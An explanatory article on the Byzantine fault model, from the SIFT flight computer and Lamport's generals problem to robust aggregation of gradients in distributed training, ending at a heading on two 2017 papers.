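# The Byzantine fault model in distributed gradient descent, and why averaging fails under it

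## How does distributed gradient descent work, and why does it average?

Distributed gradient descent trains a machine learning model on many computers at once. Each computer, or worker, uses its own share of the data to estimate how the model's parameters should change. A central server averages the estimates, updates the parameters and sends them back to the workers. Under the Byzantine fault model, which comes from distributed computing, some machines may send anything at all, whether through malfunction or malice. Few methods do better than averaging when every worker is honest, but a single Byzantine worker can ruin the average.

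### Loss, gradient and step size

A model here is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters. The vector x lists the parameters, and d is the number of them. In current systems, d is very large. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes software from the Allen Institute for AI that supports training models with 1.2 trillion parameters.

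A loss function measures how far a prediction is from the right answer. In linear regression, which *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Chen, Su and Xu, 2017) gives as the classical example, the loss is half the square of the difference between the predicted value and the true one. Training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal, 2016) distinguishes two such averages: the expected risk, taken over the whole population from which examples come, and the empirical risk, taken over the examples in hand. The expected risk matters in use, but only the empirical risk can be computed. A program that memorises its training examples has an empirical risk of zero but may do badly on new ones. From here on, Q(x) means the expected risk at parameters x.

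The gradient of Q at x, or ∇Q(x), is a vector of d slopes, one per parameter. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. Together they point in the direction of steepest ascent, so gradient descent moves the opposite way:

x ← x − γ ∇Q(x)

The positive number γ is the step size, or learning rate. Moving against the gradient reliably lowers the loss only when the step is short. Suppose a model has one parameter, x, and predicts 2x for an example whose true value is 6. The loss is ½(2x − 6)², and the best parameter is x = 3. At x = 0 the loss is 18 and the slope is −12. With γ = 0.1 the parameter moves to 1.2 and the loss drops to 6.48. With γ = 0.5 it moves past the minimum to 6, where the loss is 18 again, and with γ = 0.6 it moves to 7.2, where the loss is about 35.

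A neural network's loss surface is far less regular than this, and finding its lowest point is generally intractable. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) therefore aim only for a critical point, where the gradient is zero.

### Stochastic gradients

Computing the gradient over a whole training set means going through every example before taking a single step. Stochastic gradient descent, which goes back to Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro in 1951, instead draws one example at random at each step, or a small group of them (a mini-batch), and uses the gradient of the loss on that sample. Any one such gradient may be far from the true gradient, but if the draw is uniform, the estimate is unbiased: its expected value is the true gradient.

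Bottou and colleagues explain the appeal of stochastic steps with a training set that consists of ten copies of a smaller set. A full gradient takes ten times as much computation on the large set and carries no more information, whereas a stochastic step takes the same amount on both. Real data are often quite redundant, though not exact copies. In a test on news stories, they also compared stochastic steps with L-BFGS, an established method that used the whole training set for each step. The stochastic method had a striking advantage over the first ten passes through the data, but only after they had run it repeatedly to find a good step size.

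Estimating the gradient from samples adds noise, which matters most near the end of training. Bottou and colleagues use an illustration from Dimitri Bertsekas in which each example has its own bowl-shaped loss, and the minima are spread evenly between −1 and 1. Far to the left of −1, every sample gradient moves the parameter to the right, so progress is fast. Between −1 and 1, the sample gradients disagree, and many steps go the wrong way. For losses with a single well-defined minimum, Bottou and colleagues prove that with a fixed step size γ, the expected loss settles within a bounded distance of its minimum. The bound is proportional to γ times the variance of the gradient estimate.

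One way to shrink the remaining error is to reduce the step size γ as training goes on. The classical condition is that the step sizes sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum, as happens when γ is proportional to 1/t at step t. This works, but short steps slow training down. The other way is to reduce the variance of the gradient estimate, which a large number of workers helps to do.

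### One synchronous round

The usual arrangement has n workers and one server, often under the name "parameter server". Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, describe training as a series of synchronous rounds. Round t goes as follows:

1. The server broadcasts the current parameters x_t to all n workers.
2. Each worker i draws a random sample of data, computes the gradient of the loss on it at x_t, and returns the resulting vector V_i, which has d entries.
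3. The server combines the n vectors into one by means of an aggregation rule F, and sets x_{t+1} = x_t − γ F(V_1, …, V_n).

Under averaging, F is simply (V_1 + … + V_n)/n.

"Synchronous" means that all workers compute their gradients at the same x_t and the server updates once per round. The server therefore needs a rule for when a worker sends no gradient. In Blanchard and colleagues' model, the server uses the zero vector in its place. In Chen and colleagues' model, the server may use an arbitrary value, and the worker counts as faulty.

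At most f of the n workers may be Byzantine, and the server does not know which. In an honest round, no worker misbehaves. We assume throughout that the server is trustworthy, so it applies the rule correctly and sends every worker the true parameters. Blanchard and colleagues make this assumption explicitly, and they note that copying the server's work across several machines, a standard technique in distributed computing, can remove the single point of failure.

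Many training systems have no separate server. In the software that Tao and colleagues describe, groups of processors hold copies of the same parameters and compute gradients on different data. They then combine their gradients so that every copy has the same result and applies the same update. The machines share the server's job, but the arithmetic of the round does not change.

A small case with n = 5 and d = 2 shows a complete honest round. The parameters start at x = (0, 0), the step size is γ = 0.1, and the workers send:

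| Worker | Vector sent |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1.0, 2.0) |
| 2 | (1.2, 1.8) |
| 3 | (0.9, 2.1) |
| 4 | (0.9, 2.1) |
| 5 | (1.0, 2.0) |

The first entries add up to 5 and the second entries to 10, so the average is (1, 2). The server multiplies this by 0.1 and subtracts the result from the model's parameters, which moves the model to (−0.1, −0.2). If the server had used only worker 2's gradient, the model would have moved to (−0.12, −0.18), roughly the same direction but with that worker's sampling error left in.

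### Why the average

The simplest reason for averaging is that it gives the same gradient a single machine would compute. Suppose, as Chen and colleagues do, that N examples are divided equally among n workers, and that each worker computes the gradient over its whole share. When the server averages these gradients, it gets exactly the gradient over all N examples, while each worker does only 1/n of the computation.

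When the workers use random samples, the case for averaging is statistical. Let g be the true gradient ∇Q(x). An honest worker sends V_i = g + u_i, where u_i is noise with mean zero and expected squared length σ². The average of the n vectors is

g + (u_1 + … + u_n)/n

Its expected value is g, so the average is unbiased. Its expected squared distance from g is 1/n² times the expected squared length of the sum u_1 + … + u_n. Expanding that square gives n terms of size σ², plus cross terms that pair the noise of one worker with the noise of another. If the workers draw their samples independently, the cross terms have mean zero. What is left is nσ²/n², or

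σ²/n

Averaging over n workers thus divides the variance by n and the typical error by the square root of n. With a hundred workers, the typical error is a tenth of what it is with one.

The squared distances of the five vectors above from their mean, (1, 2), are 0, 0.08, 0.02, 0.02 and 0, which sum to 0.12. Dividing by n − 1 = 4, the usual correction when the mean is computed from the same data, gives an estimate of 0.03 for σ². The corresponding estimate for the average is 0.03/5 = 0.006. The square roots of these estimates give the typical errors, about 0.17 for a single worker's vector and about 0.08 for the average.

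If there is no reason to think one worker more accurate than another, equal weights are also the best choice. Any weighted sum whose weights add up to one is unbiased, and its variance is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. That sum is smallest when every weight is 1/n. With five workers, equal weights give a variance of 0.2σ², whereas a weight of 0.6 on one worker and 0.1 on each of the others gives 0.4σ².

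Blanchard and colleagues point out that the average is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the vectors received. In the example, that total is 0.12 at the average, (1, 2), and 0.52 at worker 2's vector. Averaging also takes little computation, because the server performs about n × d additions and doesn't compare the workers' vectors with each other.

El-Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2019), in *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning in High Dimension*, treat averaging as the optimal rule when all workers are honest and the system is synchronous, and use it as the benchmark for speed. With n workers, a rule that uses only one worker's gradient can need up to n times as many steps as averaging.

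### How far the benefit goes

The survey *Advances in Asynchronous Parallel and Distributed Optimization* (2020) attributes a nearly linear speedup in the number of machines to the combination of parallel work and lower variance, though this holds only up to a point. Bottou and colleagues show that averaging a small batch of gradients and then taking one step requires about as much total computation as taking many smaller steps, one per gradient, for the same final accuracy, so the gain comes from doing the work in parallel. The step size also cannot simply grow in proportion to the batch size, because the curvature of the loss limits how far one step can safely go, even with a precise gradient.

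Tao and colleagues give a formula for this. If B is the number of examples that go into the averaged gradient, then in a local approximation the best step size is

γ_best = γ_max / (1 + B_noise/B)

Here γ_max is the best step for a noise-free gradient, and B_noise measures the noise relative to the gradient and the curvature. When B is much smaller than B_noise, doubling the batch nearly doubles the best step. When the two are equal, the best step is half of γ_max. At nine times B_noise it reaches 90 per cent of γ_max, and averaging over a larger batch increases it very little.

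The point at which this happens in a real run is hard to predict from the formula. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025), also from the Allen Institute for AI, questions whether gradient noise is a good guide to it and measures the limit directly on language models. The useful batch size grew during training, so averaging over a large batch was worthwhile only later in the run. By starting with small batches and enlarging them, the researchers trained a model of about one billion parameters to a slightly better loss than the original run, with 43 per cent fewer gradient steps.

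### Federated learning

The variance argument requires workers to draw independent samples from the same distribution, which is easy to arrange in a data centre and much harder elsewhere. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore et al., 2016) introduced federated learning, in which the workers, called clients, are phones or similar devices. Their private data stay on the device and differ from one owner to the next. In each round the server selects a random group of clients, typically between 50 and 5,000 according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz et al., 2019). In the standard method, each selected client takes several gradient steps on its own data and sends back its updated model instead of a gradient. The server then averages the models, giving more weight to clients with more data.

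## What is a Byzantine fault, and where does the idea come from?

A machine with a Byzantine fault can behave in any way. It may go silent, send wrong values, send different values to different receivers, or coordinate with other faulty machines. The idea comes from work in the 1970s on flight-control computers, where several processors had to agree on a value even if one of them had failed.

### The aircraft problem

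Airliners of the 1970s carried computers for navigation and flight control, but the crew could manage without them. NASA was studying aircraft that would save fuel by flying with much smaller stability margins and would depend on computers for their safety. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes a computer that SRI International, a research institute in California, was developing for such aircraft. The name stands for Software Implemented Fault Tolerance. The permitted failure rate was too low to confirm by testing, so the designers set out to prove the computer's reliability mathematically.

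SIFT runs each critical task on several processors. A processor that needs the result reads every copy and takes the majority value, typically two out of three, so one wrong copy doesn't change the result. The designers made no assumptions about how a processor might fail and distinguished only between failed units and working ones.

Voting also requires the processors to stay roughly synchronized, but their clocks drift. The traditional remedy was for each clock to read all the others and set itself to the median. With three clocks, one of them faulty, the median is either a good clock's value or between two good values. Wensley and colleagues describe how this method can still fail if the faulty clock shows a different value to each good clock. Suppose clock A runs slightly fast and reads 102, while clock B reads 100. The faulty clock C shows 103 to A and 99 to B. A then has the values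 100, 102 and 103, while B has 99, 100 and 102. Each good clock's own reading is the median, so neither adjusts, and the two drift apart until the system fails.

This can happen without intent. If C's output pulse is badly degraded, slight differences between detectors are enough for A and B to register it at different times. The designers nevertheless wanted a method that would withstand the worst possible behaviour of a failed part, even if that behaviour "may seem unrealistically malicious". They would rule out only behaviour they could prove sufficiently improbable.

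In *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) turned this difficulty into a general problem. They admit that early in the SIFT project the team had "naively assumed" that simple majority voting would be enough. In their first illustration, processors exchange values and each computes the mean, but a faulty one sends different values to different processors, so their averages differ. The processors need "interactive consistency". Each processor starts with a private value, such as a clock reading, and all working processors must end up with the same list of everyone's values. The entry for any working processor must be its true value, but the entry for a faulty one can be anything. The working processors can then apply the same averaging or filtering function to the list and get the same result.

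Leslie Lamport writes in notes on the 1980 paper that the SIFT team had formulated the problem before he joined SRI. Until then, people generally assumed that three processors could tolerate one fault. Robert Shostak found a solution for four processors and proved that three are not enough, Marshall Pease extended the solution to any number of faults, and Lamport added a version with digital signatures.

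### The name

The word "Byzantine" came later, when *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the problem as a story. Lamport says he was following the example of Edsger Dijkstra's dining philosophers problem, which he thought was famous because it was about philosophers around a table. He borrowed the generals from another puzzle, sometimes called the Chinese Generals Problem, in which two generals must agree whether to attack but their messengers may never arrive. In the new version, the messengers are reliable but some of the generals are traitors.

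The main reason for writing the paper was to give the problem a new name. Lamport wanted a nationality that would offend nobody and first chose Albanian, because Albania was then a closed country and its people seemed unlikely to read the paper. Jack Goldberg, who also worked on SIFT, pointed out that there were Albanians outside Albania, so Lamport settled on Byzantine.

### The generals problem

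Several divisions of the Byzantine army surround an enemy city, each under its own general. The generals can communicate only by messenger. They need a common plan, and some of them may be traitors. Each general could send an opinion to all the others, and everyone could then follow the majority. This works only if all the loyal generals count the same votes, so Lamport and colleagues reduce the problem to passing on one general's message. That general is the commander and the rest are lieutenants. They need a procedure that meets two conditions:

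- **IC1:** All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- **IC2:** If the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order that the commander sends.

IC1 follows from IC2 when the commander is loyal. If the commander is a traitor, only IC1 applies, so the loyal lieutenants can do anything as long as they all do the same thing.

Messages in the basic version are "oral", meaning the sender has complete control over their contents. Every message arrives unaltered, the receiver knows who sent it, and a general can tell when an expected message has not arrived. A computer system needs a time-out to detect a missing message, and the time-out requires a limit on message delay and roughly synchronised clocks.

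### Three generals cannot cope with one traitor

Take a commander and two lieutenants. Lieutenant 1 is loyal. The commander's order to lieutenant 1 is "attack", but lieutenant 2 reports having received the order "retreat". Two situations fit these messages:

- **Lieutenant 2 is the traitor.** The commander ordered both lieutenants to attack, and lieutenant 2 is lying. By IC2, lieutenant 1 must attack.
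- **The commander is the traitor.** The commander ordered lieutenant 1 to attack and lieutenant 2 to retreat, and lieutenant 2 is telling the truth.

Lieutenant 1 cannot tell these situations apart and so must attack in both. But if the commander is the traitor, lieutenant 2 receives an order to retreat and a report from lieutenant 1 of an order to attack. Lieutenant 2 would receive the same messages if a loyal commander had ordered a retreat and lieutenant 1 were lying, and so must retreat. One loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats, which violates IC1.

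Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments of this kind, because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. Pease and colleagues give a rigorous proof, which holds even if the processors can exchange messages forever. Katz (2021) gives a short version in *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement*, which starts by assuming that a working procedure exists. It uses one copy of each lieutenant's program and two copies of the commander's, one with the order "retreat" and the other with "attack". The four programs form a ring: commander (retreat), lieutenant 1, lieutenant 2, commander (attack), and back to the start. Every program has two neighbours, as it would in a real run with three generals.

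In the ring, the two lieutenants receive exactly the messages they would receive in a real run where a traitorous commander runs both copies of the commander's program, so by IC1 they obey the same order. Lieutenant 1 also receives exactly the messages he would receive in a run where a loyal commander orders a retreat and lieutenant 2 is a traitor, so by IC2 lieutenant 1 retreats. By the same reasoning, lieutenant 2 attacks. This contradicts the requirement that they obey the same order, so no such procedure exists.

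The result extends to larger armies. Suppose some procedure let 3m generals cope with m traitors. Three generals could then each act out the parts of m of the 3m generals. A single traitor among the three would control at most m parts, which the procedure could handle, so three generals could cope with one traitor. Since they can't, coping with m traitors requires at least 3m + 1 generals.

Requiring only approximate agreement does not help. Lamport and colleagues consider a commander who sends a time of attack. The loyal lieutenants must attack within ten minutes of one another and, if the commander is loyal, within ten minutes of the time he sent. If three generals could do this despite a traitor, they could also solve the original problem by using 1:00 to mean "attack" and 2:00 to mean "retreat". A lieutenant with a time of 1:10 or earlier would attack, and one with 1:50 or later would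 retreat. A lieutenant with a time in between would copy the other lieutenant's decision, or retreat if the other had not decided either.

### Four generals can

With a commander and three lieutenants, one extra round of messages is enough. The procedure has three steps:

1. The commander sends an order to each lieutenant.
2. Each lieutenant passes on the order received to the other two.
3. Each lieutenant now has three reports of the order, one direct and two second-hand, and obeys the majority. If there is no majority, the lieutenant retreats.

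Suppose first that the commander is loyal and lieutenant 3 is a traitor. The commander sends "attack" to all three. Lieutenants 1 and 2 pass on "attack", while lieutenant 3 tells both of them "retreat". In another run, all three lieutenants are loyal and the commander is the traitor, sending "attack" to lieutenants 1 and 3 and "retreat" to lieutenant 2. All three pass on what they received. The loyal lieutenants end up with these reports:

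| Traitor | Loyal lieutenant | From the commander | From the other lieutenants | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant 3 | 1 | attack | attack (from 2), retreat (from 3) | attack |
| Lieutenant 3 | 2 | attack | attack (from 1), retreat (from 3) | attack |
| Commander | 1 | attack | retreat (from 2), attack (from 3) | attack |
| Commander | 2 | retreat | attack (from 1), attack (from 3) | attack |
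| Commander | 3 | attack | attack (from 1), retreat (from 2) | attack |

A traitorous lieutenant can corrupt only one of the three reports that each loyal lieutenant has. If the commander is the traitor, he can send any three orders, but the lieutenants are then all loyal, so they share the same three reports and reach the same decision. Lieutenant 2 attacks even though the commander ordered him to retreat.

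To handle more traitors, Lamport and colleagues apply the procedure recursively. Each lieutenant passes on the order by acting as commander in a smaller version of the procedure, designed for one traitor fewer. This works against m traitors whenever there are at least 3m + 1 generals, so more than two thirds of them must be loyal. Messages pass along chains of up to m + 1 steps, and with n generals their number can reach (n − 1)(n − 2) … (n − m − 1), which is 3,024 for ten generals and three traitors. Later researchers found procedures in which the traffic grows only with the square of n.

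The SIFT team planned to synchronise its clocks in the same way. With four or more clocks, each processor first obtains the same list of readings as the others. It then discards any reading that is not close to at least two others and sets its clock to the median of the rest.

### What signatures change

In the three-general case, a traitor can misreport an order undetected because nobody can check the report. Lamport and colleagues therefore consider signed messages. They assume that nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message without detection, and that any general can verify a signature.

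Three generals can now cope with one traitor. If the commander signs "attack" for lieutenant 1 and "retreat" for lieutenant 2, the lieutenants exchange the orders and see that the commander signed both. They then know that the commander is a traitor, and they follow the same fixed rule, such as retreating. If lieutenant 2 is the traitor instead, lieutenant 2 cannot forge a signed "retreat" from the commander, so lieutenant 1 attacks as ordered. With longer chains of signatures, the procedure works for any number of traitors, though agreement is meaningful only if at least two generals are loyal.

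Lamport's notes on the 1980 paper give another figure. They put the requirement with signatures at 2n + 1 processors, where n counts the faulty ones, so 2m + 1 for m faults. Yet the 1980 paper itself proves that interactive consistency is possible with authenticators, a form of signature, however many processors are faulty. The two figures make sense for different problems. In the generals problem, one machine has a value to pass on. In Byzantine agreement, every machine starts with a value of its own, and if all the honest machines start with the same value, they must all settle on it. Momose and Ren (2020), in *Optimal Communication Complexity of Authenticated Byzantine Agreement*, give the limits for both problems when there is a known limit on message delay:

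| Problem | Unsigned messages | Signed messages |
|---|---|---|
| One machine passes on a value (generals problem) | n ≥ 3m + 1 | any number of faults |
| Every machine starts with a value (Byzantine agreement) | n ≥ 3m + 1 | n ≥ 2m + 1 |

Even with signatures, machines cannot guarantee agreement if half of them may be faulty. In a system of two machines, A reports that it started with 0 and B reports that it started with 1. If B is faulty and lying about its value, A is the only honest machine and must settle on 0. If A is the one lying, B must settle on 1. If both are honest, each receives the same messages it would have received from a faulty partner, so A settles on 0 and B on 1, and they disagree. Signatures don't prevent this because they prove which machine sent a value, not that the machine started with it.

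The figure 2m + 1 also applies to voting among copies of a program. Schneider (1990), in *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach*, explains that with 2m + 1 copies, most outputs are still correct after m Byzantine failures. Lamport does not specify the problem in his notes, but processors that act on a vote, as SIFT's do, need an honest majority, and so does training. Momose and Ren add that if messages may take any length of time, agreement needs more than two thirds of the machines to be honest, even with signatures.

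### Crashes, wrong values and arbitrary behaviour

Classes of fault differ in how much a faulty machine may do. The mildest is the crash, in which a machine stops. Schneider defines a stricter version, the fail-stop failure, in which the other machines can also detect that it has stopped. Then m + 1 copies of a program are enough to survive m failures, because at least one copy is still running and any running copy gives correct answers.

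A machine with a wrong-value fault keeps running but sends the same incorrect value to every receiver. A machine with a Byzantine fault can behave in any way, so crashes and wrong-value faults are special cases. In the earlier training example, worker 2 computed the gradient (1.2, 1.8). After a crash, it would send nothing. With a wrong-value fault, it might send (−1.2, −1.8) to every receiver. With a Byzantine fault, it could send that vector to one receiver and the correct gradient to another, or behave correctly for a thousand rounds and then stop.

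The Byzantine model puts no limits on what a faulty machine does, so it covers both malfunction and malice. If a procedure is proved to work whatever m machines send, the proof holds regardless of why they send it. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* names software bugs, operator mistakes and malicious attacks as causes of arbitrary behaviour in online services. Schneider argues that a design that relies on assumptions about how parts fail may itself fail if those assumptions are false, so systems on which lives depend should tolerate Byzantine failures. For most other applications, Schneider thinks it is enough to assume fail-stop failures. Lamport and colleagues also accept that tolerating arbitrary faults seems inherently to require a lot of resources, and that the only way to require fewer is to assume something about the faults.

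The cause of a fault still matters when engineers build a system to fit the model. A signature can be very simple if it only has to guard against random malfunction. Lamport and colleagues suggest multiplying the message, written as a number, by a secret odd number and keeping the remainder after division by P, a large power of two. A malfunctioning processor that does not hold the secret number has only a 1 in P chance of producing the right result. Designing signatures that withstand an intelligent attacker is a problem in cryptography. Lamport later complained that most people had missed this distinction and rejected the signed procedures as requiring too much computation, even where a simple signature would have been enough.

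The choice of m also depends on what causes the faults. Schneider notes that designers typically base m on statistics on component reliability and assume that the copies fail independently. Those statistics are of little use against an attacker, who may be able to take over many identical machines by the same method.

### Equivocation

The original problem is hard because of equivocation, in which a faulty machine sends different information to different receivers. The faulty clock in SIFT defeats the median by showing two different times, and the traitorous commander divides the lieutenants by sending two different orders.

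Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya (2019), in *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model*, study agreement when faulty machines cannot equivocate, that is, send different values to different machines. In their model, all of a machine's neighbours receive the same messages from it, so a faulty machine can send any value, but its neighbours will notice if it sends two different ones. If every machine is a neighbour of every other, agreement despite m faulty machines requires 2m + 1 machines in total instead of 3m + 1. The paper also covers an intermediate case, in which only some of the faulty machines can equivocate, and shows how the network requirements grow with the number that can.

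Equivocation is hard to prevent in hardware, even if all processors read an input from the same wire. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input unit could put a marginal signal on the wire, which some processors would read as 0 and others as 1. *uBFT* (2022), a system for keeping copies of a service consistent, uses a small trusted component that can fail only by crashing. If such a component prevents equivocation, and signatures let one machine prove to another what it received, 2m + 1 copies are enough even when messages may take any length of time. Tolerating crashes alone requires that many under the same conditions, because a slow machine cannot be told apart from a stopped one.

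A faulty component that cannot equivocate can still send a wrong value. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that a solution to the generals problem guarantees only that all the processors use the same value. In the training round described earlier, the workers deal only with one trustworthy server, so they agree on the model without exchanging messages among themselves, and a Byzantine worker cannot send different vectors to different receivers. It can still send the server a harmful vector, and no agreement procedure can prevent that.

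## How did the Byzantine model reach machine learning?

The classical protection against Byzantine faults is replication, which works badly for training. From 2013, researchers in distributed computing, statistics and optimisation each solved part of the problem of learning with faulty machines. In 2017, two papers applied the Byzantine model to gradient descent in many dimensions.

### Replication and its cost in training

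In state machine replication, several machines run copies of the same deterministic program and agree on every input and its order. A majority vote on their outputs then hides the errors of faulty copies, as in SIFT. This is practical when one machine could do all the work and the others are there only to guard against faults.

Training uses many machines because one is too slow. In March 2017 Blanchard and colleagues considered two ways to apply replication to training, having the machines agree on either the data or the update, and rejected both.

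If the machines agree on the data, they all receive the same sample and compute the same gradient, and a vote removes the wrong answers. But each machine then does the whole computation and needs a copy of the data. Because the n gradients are identical, the variance stays at σ² instead of falling to σ²/n, so five machines would learn no faster than one. Blanchard and colleagues write that these drawbacks "defeat the entire purpose of distributing the work".

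If the machines agree on the update instead, each can work on its own data. But an agreement procedure only ensures that they all adopt the same update, even if a Byzantine machine proposed it. To check that an update comes from a correct computation on real data, the other machines would have to repeat the computation, which brings back the duplicated work of the first method.

A compromise is to give each piece of work to 2f + 1 machines and have them vote on the result. With a hundred workers and f = 10, each group needs 21 workers, so only four complete groups can form, producing four independent gradients per round. In *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning*, Liu (2021) treats such redundant work as one of two main lines of research. In the other, each machine does a different piece of the work, and researchers look for a method that gives acceptable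 results even if some machines fail.

### Corrupted data on many machines

Statisticians had long studied how to learn from data that contain outliers. They measure robustness by the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. It is zero for the mean and one half for the median. *Distributed Robust Learning* (Feng, Xu and Mannor, 2015), first posted in September 2014, examined how the breakdown point changes when many machines share the data.

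One approach starts with a learning method that is already robust on one machine, such as a form of linear regression with breakdown point λ*. It divides the data evenly among k machines, runs the method on each, and combines the k results. Averaging, the obvious way to combine them, can reduce the breakdown point to λ*/k.

Suppose a method has a breakdown point, λ*, of 40 per cent and is run on 10,000 examples. On a single machine, it would take about 4,000 outliers to break it. If the examples are split evenly among ten machines, each has 1,000, and 400 outliers on the same machine are enough to make its result arbitrary. The average of the ten results can then be arbitrary too, so the breakdown point falls from 40 per cent to 4 per cent.

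This is the worst case, but outliers tend to cluster in time series, images and video. Shuffling the data before the split would spread them out, though Feng and colleagues consider this impractical for very large datasets. They replace the average with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the k results. It stays near the true value as long as a clear majority of the results do. Outliers must therefore ruin the results of about half of the machines to break it, and ruining each result requires a share λ* of that machine's examples to be outliers. The breakdown point is therefore at least λ*/2, or 20 per cent in the example.

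The guarantee holds regardless of why a machine's result is wrong. Feng and colleagues mention outliers, breakdowns, delays and communication errors. Their theorem allows some of the machines to return arbitrary results, so in effect it covers Byzantine machines.

However, each machine finishes learning from its own data and sends its result only once, so the method is not gradient descent. Chen and colleagues later objected that this works only if each machine has far more examples than the model has parameters. A phone with a few thousand sentences cannot train a million-parameter model by itself, but it can compute a gradient that helps train one.

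### Su and Vaidya's impossibility result

Liu credits Lili Su and Nitin Vaidya, of the University of Illinois, with the first formal statement of Byzantine fault-tolerant optimisation. *Byzantine Multi-Agent Optimization* (Su and Vaidya, 2015) sets out a problem with no server. Each of n machines has a private cost function of a single number x, and each function is convex (bowl-shaped). The machines exchange messages, and all the non-faulty ones must output the same x. Ideally, this x minimises the average cost of the non-faulty machines.

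Ordinary Byzantine agreement is a special case, because a machine that starts with the bit a can use the cost function (x − a)². The machines must therefore satisfy the classical condition n > 3f.

Su and Vaidya prove that even then no procedure can achieve the ideal goal for all cost functions if one machine may be faulty. The smallest case has four machines:

| Machine | Cost function | Value of x with the lowest cost |
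|---|---|---|
| 1 | (x + 1)² | −1 |
| 2 | x² + 2 | 0 |
| 3 | x² + 3 | 0 |
| 4 | (x − 1)² | 1 |

Suppose all four machines follow the procedure with these functions, but one is faulty and its function should not count. If machine 4 is faulty, the correct output minimises the average cost of machines 1, 2 and 3, which gives x = −1/3. If machine 1 is faulty, the correct output is x = 1/3. Machines 2 and 3 receive the same messages in both cases, so they must give the same output, which is wrong in at least one of them.

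The argument resembles the one about three generals, but here the faulty machine sends every machine the same plausible function instead of sending different machines different messages. Signatures would not help, and neither would a trusted server, because it would receive the same four functions in both cases.

Su and Vaidya therefore settle for a weaker goal. The output must minimise a weighted sum of the honest machines' cost functions, with non-negative weights that add up to one. Equal weights would achieve the original goal. If there are h honest machines, no procedure can guarantee non-zero weights for more than h − f of them, and Su and Vaidya give procedures that reach this limit.

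In one of these, the machines share their cost functions and look for a value of x at which the slopes add up to zero after the f largest and f smallest are discarded. In the example, the slopes at x = 0 are 2, 0, 0 and −2. With f = 1, only the two zeros remain, so the output is 0. If machine 4 is faulty, this output minimises a weighted sum in which machines 2 and 3 each have weight ½ and machine 1, though honest, has none. The procedure protects against a faulty machine by ignoring extreme slopes, even when they come from an honest machine with unusual data.

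In the second part of the work, from July 2015, Su and Vaidya explain the difficulty informally. Only the machine itself knows its cost function, so if it lies or crashes, the others cannot recover that function. Two kinds of redundancy can help. One is to give the same function to several machines. With two functions and f = 1, repeating each function three times is enough, but this again multiplies the work. The other kind is already present when the functions share a minimum. If all the functions have the same single lowest point, and the machines know this, each machine can find it without help.

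Workers that draw their data from the same distribution are close to this last case. They all have the same expected loss Q, so leaving some of them out does not change which parameters are best. But no worker can compute Q exactly, so their estimates still have to be combined to reduce the noise. Both 2017 papers assume that honest workers share this objective. When phones hold data that differ from one owner to the next, the assumption fails and the impossibility result applies again.

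### Agreement on vectors

Su and Vaidya's cost functions have only one variable. Distributed computing already had a form of agreement for vectors, multidimensional approximate agreement, which two groups introduced in 2013. Each of n machines starts with a vector of d numbers, and up to f machines are Byzantine. The honest machines must end up with vectors that are close to one another and lie in the convex hull of the honest inputs, which is the smallest convex region that contains those inputs. The convex hull of three points in a plane, for example, is the triangle with those points as its corners.

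This guarantee is attractive for training because every point in the hull is a weighted average of honest vectors. To obtain it, a machine finds the convex hull of every group of n − f vectors among those it has received. At least one group contains only honest vectors, so any point that lies in all the hulls also lies in the honest hull. The set of such points is called the safe area. Each machine moves to a point in its safe area, sends that point to the others, and repeats until the machines' points are close together.

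The safe area can be empty. With three vectors in a plane, one of them Byzantine, the groups of two give the three sides of a triangle, and no point lies on all three. The same happens in higher dimensions, so the number of machines n has to grow with the number of dimensions d. With synchronous communication, tolerating f Byzantine machines requires n > 3f and n > (d + 1)f. Training a model with a billion parameters while tolerating one Byzantine machine would therefore take more than a billion machines. Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues (2025), in *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning*, conclude that the safe-area method is only of theoretical interest for their purposes.

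In 2017, Blanchard and colleagues objected mainly to the amount of computation, which they put at the order of n^d for each machine, where n is the number of machines and d is the number of dimensions. Ten robots meeting on a plane would each need about a hundred steps. With d = 20, each would need about 10²⁰, and they cited a 2015 language model with 160 billion parameters, each of which counts as a dimension.

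These obstacles remain in more recent work. Melnyk (2026), in *Faster Convergence of Multidimensional Approximate Agreement via Smallest Enclosing Balls*, presents a rule that brings the machines' vectors together faster, with the radius of the smallest ball around the honest vectors shrinking each round to at most about 71 per cent of its previous size. But the required number of machines still grows with d, because no method can guarantee an output in the convex hull with fewer. The rule's computation also grows exponentially with d.

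Reaching agreement on each coordinate separately takes much less computation. As Melnyk notes, this guarantees only that the result lies in a box around the honest vectors. Suppose the honest vectors are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Taking the median of each coordinate gives (0, 0, 0), which is in the box but not in the triangle between the three vectors. If these were gradients, the model would not move, although every weighted average of them would move it. *Centroid Approximation with Multidimensional Approximate Agreement Protocols* (2023) gives up the convex-hull guarantee to tolerate more Byzantine machines and come closer to the honest average.

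### The two papers of 2017

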